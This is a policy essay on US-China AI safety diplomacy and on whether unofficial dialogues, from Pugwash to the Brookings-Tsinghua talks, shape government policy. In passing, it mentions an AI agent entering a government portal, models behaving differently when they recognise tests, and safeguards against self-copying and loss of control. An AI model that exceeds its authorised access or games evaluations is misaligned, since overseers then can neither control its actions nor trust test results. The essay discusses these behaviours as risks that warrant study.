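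The chairmen compared these models with Chinese equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread through American telephone networks because it was cheap and worked well. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which produced the report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned that removing such technology later takes years and costs taxpayers billions of dollars. It found that Chinese developers had taken much of their apparent progress from American models, and it called the release of downloadable models a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. It also acknowledged that the United States has no alternative at the price and performance buyers want.

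The report is a political document and does not bind the Trump administration, but its findings make joint work harder to defend in Congress. If Chinese developers are already taking capabilities from American models, an exchange of test methods looks like it would give them more American know-how.

However, the chairmen warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect, and this finding could support an exchange. If they do, both countries need better evaluations, and American testers would learn from how Chinese developers test their own models. The chairmen do not draw this conclusion, and their recommendations concentrate on American alternatives, defences and work with allies.

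The case of Zhipu, a Chinese developer, shows how hard it would be to choose partners. Zhipu signed the safety pledges that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, which Siddiqui and colleagues cite as a sign that Chinese industry was still willing to take part. The House report has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyberspace force. An American official could see the company as an obvious participant in safety talks or as one to exclude, and many other Chinese laboratories might raise the same problem.

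### Can risk talks be kept apart from competition?

Washington says the two countries can hold AI safety talks while they compete. It argues that rivals racing to build better models can still want to avoid an accident, and that a shared danger is reason enough to talk. If the United States had to relax its chip limits in return for safety talks, Beijing could then ask for a new concession before each meeting.

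Beijing objects that the restrictions damage the relationship the talks depend on. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Guo Jiakun says the November rule stretches the idea of national security, holds back Chinese industry without justification and interferes with China's trade with other countries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Chinese officials also want cooperation to cover the development of AI as well as its risks. An older Chinese regulation that Siddiqui and colleagues quote promises international cooperation on AI "in an equal and mutually beneficial way".

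Joint development fails the second test by design, but Washington could offer something smaller. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a country could share a technique that reliably stops AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval, as long as sharing it reveals no commercial or military secrets. That would give China a technical benefit without sending it any chips, although it probably wouldn't satisfy officials who mainly want the restrictions lifted.

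The American government does not entirely separate the two subjects either. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed the Commerce Department to issue it, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury has also led much of the work on the AI Dialogue, so Chinese negotiators may discuss shared risks with a department that has just helped tighten the limits on China. ABC News reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, concern for relations with China had already affected chip policy.

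The events of that week still give Washington's position some support. Beijing condemned the rule on 17 November, but two days later Xi met Trump and asked for coordination on the security risks of AI. The chip dispute may have made technical work harder, though, since neither government has reported a separate session of the AI Dialogue that month.

### The Brookings discussion of October 2026

On 6 October, less than two weeks after Xi's state visit, specialists at a Brookings event discussed what a workable first stage might look like. The fullest published account is in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, which also reported doubts.

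Kyle Chan proposed starting with "selective sharing", in which the two governments would exchange limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, before negotiating exactly what each must disclose. They could begin, for instance, with the OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government portal in June, and compare whether each would have reported such a case and to whom. This passes all four tests easily, because discussing a public case reveals no new secrets and both sides can check the facts. Officials would mainly learn how their counterparts judge an incident.

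Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued for technical exchanges, which he thought could improve safety without binding either country to limits. He hoped for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. His examples were tests for loss of control, secure environments that can contain a model during testing, and ways to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. The last subject suits rivals particularly well because a developer that cannot trust its own test results has a problem whatever its rival does, and the two sides can discuss it without mentioning weapons. They would need to keep the details of some tests private, because a model trained on those details might recognise the tests.

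James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a framework at this stage. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need, and he preferred to work on standards, principles and guidelines. His position is close to what Bucknall and colleagues concluded about protocols, and it fits Siddiqui and colleagues' finding of only moderate agreement on dangerous capabilities.

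Chan also insisted that the governments themselves had to be involved, even if official talks achieved little at first. He said Chinese participants need a "green light from the top" before they can engage seriously.

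## Do unofficial dialogues change what governments do?

Ryan Hass, who worked on China policy in the White House before joining the Brookings Institution, has met scepticism about unofficial dialogues in and out of government. In the July 2026 Brookings podcast, he asked R. David Edelman, another former official, to respond to it. Edelman said such talks let people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability", and that officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies of every question. His points explain why the talks could be useful, but it is harder to show that they have changed policy.

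### Four routes to influence

Participants can carry messages back to their governments. If those messages mattered, an official's memo or diary should mention something the official learned from a participant and had not already learned through embassies or summits.

Participants in unofficial dialogues can also try out a proposal that neither government has to defend. The sign of success would be an idea that is recorded at an unofficial meeting before any government proposes it and later appears in an official text.

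Much of the work is the more modest task of agreeing on what words mean. A shared vocabulary has had an effect if negotiators use it, or if a quarrel ends because the two sides discover they meant different things by the same term. Participants may also hold office later, and evidence of an effect would then be that they used contacts they had made at the talks or acted on something they had learned there.

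The fact that an agreement followed a meeting is weak evidence that the meeting influenced governments. Rani points out in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* that the conditions that improve relations between countries also make unofficial talks more likely, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the talks. The Beijing series has this problem because all its numbered sessions took place when relations were already improving.

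### Pugwash and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1957, scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries met for the first time to discuss nuclear weapons, in the Canadian town of Pugwash. Their conferences continue today, and supporters often credit them with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited each superpower to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles.

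American scientists had come to think that such defences were dangerous. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and a defence that can stop 200. If one side launched all its missiles, 800 would get through. But a side that struck first and destroyed 800 of the other's missiles could then stop the remaining 200. Each government would know this about the other, so in a crisis both would have a reason to fire first. In calmer times, each would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defence.

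In slides that Pugwash (2025) posted, the physicist Frank von Hippel gives the usual account, in which American scientists convinced Soviet scientists, who then convinced their leaders. Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* credits Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov with helping to persuade Moscow. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, reports that people closely involved in the negotiations also gave Pugwash direct credit.

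The primary evidence is more mixed. In December 1967 a Soviet-American offshoot of Pugwash met in Moscow for three days, and the American notes survive in the National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*. The notes clearly show that participants carried messages. Paul Doty, the American chairman, said the most useful message his group could take home to its government would be the Soviet view of what would be possible after the Vietnam War.

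The Soviet government had little need for anyone to relay the discussions, because its own officials attended. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists a delegate who was a lieutenant general and helped run Soviet military industry, as well as observers from the General Staff, the Foreign Ministry and the KGB.

The notes give less support to the idea that the Americans had persuaded their Soviet hosts. Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet side, recalled an American proposal of 1964 to ban missile defences. The Soviet scientists had opposed it and had not thought it worth analysing, because it left out offensive missiles. In his account, the Americans had changed their position by 1967, and he was pleased that they now wanted to discuss offensive missiles and defences together.

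He may have put it that way for the observers' benefit. He also agreed to discuss how to keep ABM systems "thin", so he had accepted some kind of limit by then. Rani cites two American scientists who knew him and thought informal meetings in 1964 had made him more sympathetic to their argument.

The new American position was not news to the Soviet leadership either. President Lyndon Johnson had told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967 that he wanted talks on offensive as well as defensive weapons, according to Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes how Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, explained to a "bemused" Kosygin at the same summit why missile defences were destabilising.

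Even the original idea had reached Moscow through official channels. In January 1964, the director of the American arms control agency suggested over lunch to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, that both countries could give up building a major ABM system, according to Dobrynin's memoirs (quoted in PIR Center, 2024).

Participants in the Pugwash conferences disagreed about their record. In Moscow the geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov complained that not one Pugwash proposal had come into force. But according to a Soviet report from September 1972, four months after the ABM Treaty was signed, several Pugwash proposals had helped in working out treaties. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) reproduces the passage from the report, which was found in Millionshchikov's papers, and lists six agreements that Millionshchikov traced to Pugwash,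 including the ABM Treaty and the partial test ban of 1963. The test ban already existed when Vinogradov complained, so the two men evidently counted differently. Millionshchikov also had a reason to count generously, because the report was meant for the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and concerned his own organisation.

Rani finds strong evidence that the meetings changed Soviet scientists' minds, but only weak evidence that the scientists then persuaded their government. Soviet leaders may have decided that missile defence would never work, so they lost little by giving it up for an arms agreement. Or they may have remained hopeful about the technology until scientists warned them of its dangers. Rani considers these two explanations about equally likely but still counts the treaty as a major success for unofficial diplomacy, which is generous given how uncertain the scientists'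 influence is.

There is less evidence for the other two routes. On vocabulary, the scientists in Moscow could not agree on what a "thin" defence meant. When an American suggested "limited" instead, Millionshchikov replied that all systems were limited, just as all were thin.

Henry Kissinger is the clearest example of a participant who later held office. He attended as a Harvard professor and White House consultant and became national security adviser 13 months later. But in the notes he speaks mostly about Vietnam, and in office he had his own private channel to Dobrynin.

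Pugwash is also close to a best case for unofficial dialogue. Evangelista, whose research underlies much of the argument that Pugwash had influence, lists reasons why the same approach might not work with China. Respect for scientists gave them privileged access to Soviet leaders, and contacts with Americans were rare enough to be special. Chinese and American specialists meet far more often, and Evangelista leaves open whether Chinese scientists have comparable access to their leaders.

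### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and the Lima statement

The closest modern equivalent is the AI and national security dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University's security centre have run since October 2019. Participants explained their methods in a Brookings webinar transcript, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

The teams published nothing for the first few years. Early on, each team wrote memos about how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, considered these memos among the most valuable exchanges, because a country that believes its rival is ignoring the dangers has an incentive to cut corners too.

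The teams also worked through imagined crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of them, would describe an accident with an AI-enabled weapon without saying which country had caused it. When the teams met in person, she put Chinese and American players on the same side. The scenarios each team chose also showed which dangers it feared most.

Shared vocabulary is the best-documented result. The two teams published a glossary of AI terms in August 2024. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they compared their definitions of the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality", without trying to merge them.

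The Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons came three months after the glossary. People connected with the dialogue have claimed different amounts of credit for this:

- Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defence who heads the American team, said that the aim had emerged as an area of agreement in the talks and that the presidents later endorsed it.
- Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation funds the dialogue, said the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".
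- Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of the discussions with laying the groundwork.

Forrest's version is the easiest to doubt. Nine months before the glossary appeared, Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) described high hopes for a joint statement, including a reported pledge on AI and nuclear warheads. The Lima sentence also needs hardly any technical definition.

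The claim that the dialogue laid groundwork is more plausible. Schneider recalls that the teams' first attempt at scenarios included AI and nuclear use, so they were discussing the subject early. But Washington had already adopted the principle in its 2022 nuclear posture review, while China first made the statement in Lima, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The dialogue would therefore have had to influence Beijing. No Chinese official is known to have credited it, and an American official had publicly urged China to make the same promise in May 2024.

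The governments' own AI talks in Geneva that month are evidence against unofficial dialogues having a large effect. Specialists had been meeting unofficially for more than four years by then, and good preparation of that kind should have given the two sides similar expectations of the agenda and of what the talks would achieve. Yet Hass calls the official session "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations of both.

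Xiao Qian, of the Tsinghua centre, believes the dialogue achieved its original aim of building understanding and trust among the experts, although tension between the governments limited its progress. The evidence supports that modest claim much better than the claim that the dialogue led directly to what the two governments agreed in Lima.

### Other unofficial meetings of 2025 and 2026

The August dialogue had plenty of company.

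| Date and place | Hosts | Participants | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Tsinghua's security centre; Carnegie Endowment | Scholars and trade specialists | Trade, India, regional groupings |
| 20–22 October 2025, Guizhou | National Committee on US-China Relations; China Foundation for International & Strategic Studies | Former officials and experts | Military relations, Taiwan, South China Sea, cybersecurity |
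| 16–17 December 2025, Beijing | Grandview Institute; Inter Mediate, a British mediation group | Retired commanders, former diplomats, nuclear specialists | Nuclear deterrence, AI and nuclear risk, crisis prevention |
| February 2026, New York | Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs; National Committee on US-China Relations | Former senior officials, scholars, business leaders | Not given in the Chinese account |
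| 27 May 2026, Beijing | A Chinese state media group's think tank; Carter Center | More than 50 scholars and experts | Trade, exchanges between ordinary people |
| 25 August 2026, Beijing | International Department; Asia Society | About 40 officials, scholars, business and cultural figures | Political trust, trade, health, food security, AI |
| 26–27 August 2026, Singapore | S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies | More than 40 defence officials, academics and industry experts from three countries | Risk of miscalculation, competition in technology |

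The December 2025 meeting had far more expertise relevant to AI and nuclear weapons than the August one. Its American participants included a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a former head of US Strategic Command, according to CUSEF (2025), the Hong Kong foundation that supported the meeting. The Chinese participants included a researcher from the academy that develops China's nuclear weapons. Participants generally agreed that the two countries should keep talking about strategic security, but the foundation's account contains no specific proposal on AI.

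The August delegation's meeting with a member of the Party's Standing Committee was unusual, but access to senior officials is fairly common. After the talks in Guizhou, the Americans met a deputy head of the International Department, representatives of a Chinese military academy, and Ma Zhaoxu, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. They then met the American ambassador, which gave them a chance to tell their own government what they had heard.

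Several of the other meetings had little to do with AI. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the "2025 U.S.-China Track II Dialogue"* (2025) shows that the Carnegie talks focused on trade and regional politics, and Li describes a May meeting mostly about trade and academic exchange. Tsinghua CISS's *Da Wei Attends the Third Meeting* (2026), on the New York talks, also links to a notice of the 14th round of the centre's AI dialogue. An official who heard a good idea about AI in 2026 could have got it from any of several meetings, so it is hard to credit one of them.

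### Did the August meeting influence the September agreement?

The presidents agreed in May to hold the AI talks that their governments announced in September (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*), so the August dialogue cannot have caused them. By July, Hass was saying that the May announcement had created an expectation of progress by September.

The incident channel also predates the dialogue, if Rudd is right that the governments agreed on it in principle in May. Chinese specialists were publicly proposing something similar at about that time. The newsletter *China, US Launch AI Dialogue* reports that a researcher at the Tsinghua centre suggested ways to communicate about AI incidents and warned that others could mistake a malfunction for an attack. No published remark from the August meeting mentions a channel.

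The best evidence of influence is that Wang Yi's account of the September summit echoed Gu Minde's August remarks on the two countries' strengths and on preventing misuse. But both ideas were already common, and Xinhua may well have printed Gu's remarks because they matched what Beijing already intended to say.

The dialogue may have had effects that left no public trace. For example, Chinese officials could have learned which AI risks worried the visitors most and adjusted how they presented the agreement. Outsiders are unlikely to see the internal International Department memo that would prove this. Based on the public evidence, the September agreement would probably have looked the same without the August meeting.

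### Party discipline and Party influence

Critics often object that the two sides do not meet on equal terms. American participants argue with one another and with their own government in public, while Chinese participants, in the critics' view, deliver a Party-approved position, learn what the Americans really think and reveal nothing in return. Liu Haixing's speech in August, which followed Xi's definition of stability point by point, fits that description. Schneider noticed a similar imbalance in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, where the Americans could discuss their military's published AI policies but were still waiting for comparable Chinese statements.

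Government control can also make a participant a better messenger. A Chinese scholar who needs permission to attend will probably have to report afterwards, so officials would learn what the Americans said. The Soviet government controlled who could go to the Pugwash conferences and monitored its delegates, yet Rani finds that some of them changed their minds.

Chinese experts sometimes disagree in public. At the Brookings webinar, Lu Chuanying gave a personal view that current technology would not lead to AI with general human abilities, while Xiao described a fierce debate in China on the question. But this is a fairly safe subject, and the same people might speak much less freely about Taiwan or chip controls.

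Some critics make the more serious charge that the Party uses such events to cultivate influential Americans. In January 2018 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, warned the University of Texas at Austin against taking money from CUSEF, arguing that it could help spread Chinese propaganda. The university turned the money down. Later that year a working group convened by the Hoover Institution and the Asia Society's own Center on US-China Relations published a report on Chinese influence that named the International Department among the bodies involved. Xinhua's feature on the August dialogue lends these critics some support, because it listed the visitors' ability to carry China's voice back to the United States among the meeting's benefits.

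The best reply is that all diplomacy involves persuasion and experienced people can recognise it. A retired admiral who once commanded American nuclear forces is unlikely to lose his judgment during two days in Beijing. But this reply is most convincing when outsiders can check who paid and what the participants said. CUSEF at least announced its support for the December meeting. The funding for the August dialogue is unknown and the Americans have published no account of their own, so the objection is stronger in that case.

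### Business interests

In November 2023 Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected to a dinner with Xi in San Francisco that American executives could pay to attend. He asked the hosts, the US-China Business Council and the National Committee on US-China Relations, to disclose who had bought tickets.

Both organisations are prominent in unofficial talks. Craig Allen, who ran the council at the time of the dinner, and Sean Stein, who runs it now, were two of the five named Americans at the August dialogue. Evan Greenberg, who led the American side in New York in February, heads the insurer Chubb, which controls a Chinese insurance group. People in these positions have good reason to want calm relations and to avoid offending their hosts.

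They also know things that scholars often don't, such as how a Chinese regulation works in practice. The council's own survey shows that its members will complain about Chinese policy when asked. But a person whose main concern is open trade has little reason to press a host about dangerous AI models. The American organisers could invite more technical specialists who have no business interests in China, without excluding companies.

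### Talk in place of action

Gallagher and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that the United States should try to win its competition with China instead of managing it. Applied to AI, their argument implies that Beijing gives up almost nothing by talking, while Washington gets a reason to postpone measures that might work, such as tighter chip controls. Talks can also reassure the public that somebody is dealing with a danger when nobody is.

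If Trump was right that the commerce secretary may have held back restrictions on a Singapore company to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, the risk is real. But Washington tightened its chip rules in November, two months after announcing the AI talks, so talks do not always prevent new restrictions.

Defenders of unofficial dialogue often answer that it is useful even without an agreement. Frederick Choo, a senior Singaporean defence official, said at the August exchange in Singapore that its greatest value often lay in understanding the assumptions and constraints behind each side's position, according to the Singapore Ministry of Defence's *RSIS 7th Trilateral Exchange 2026 Examines the Next Phase of US-China Relations* (2026). He added that many of the exchanges had later informed official policy discussions. This may be true, but the ministry gives no example, and almost any meeting could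 be said to inform policy discussions.

Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, made a more hard-headed case for dialogue in July 2026. According to Chow, Chu told an Asia Society event in San Francisco that talking lets Washington see where China is going with AI, including its "successes and failures". She thought a country that refused to talk would lose the ability to understand its rival's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

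Chu's argument is a good answer to people who see talks only as a favour to Beijing. If she is right, the United States could also gain more than China from a candid exchange, because American companies and officials already publish so much. But she was defending talks between governments, whose experts can check what they hear against intelligence. Private visitors usually can't, and a Chinese participant who suspects them of looking for weaknesses will say less. How much the August delegation learned would depend on what its hosts said about AI, and none of their remarks on the subject have been published.
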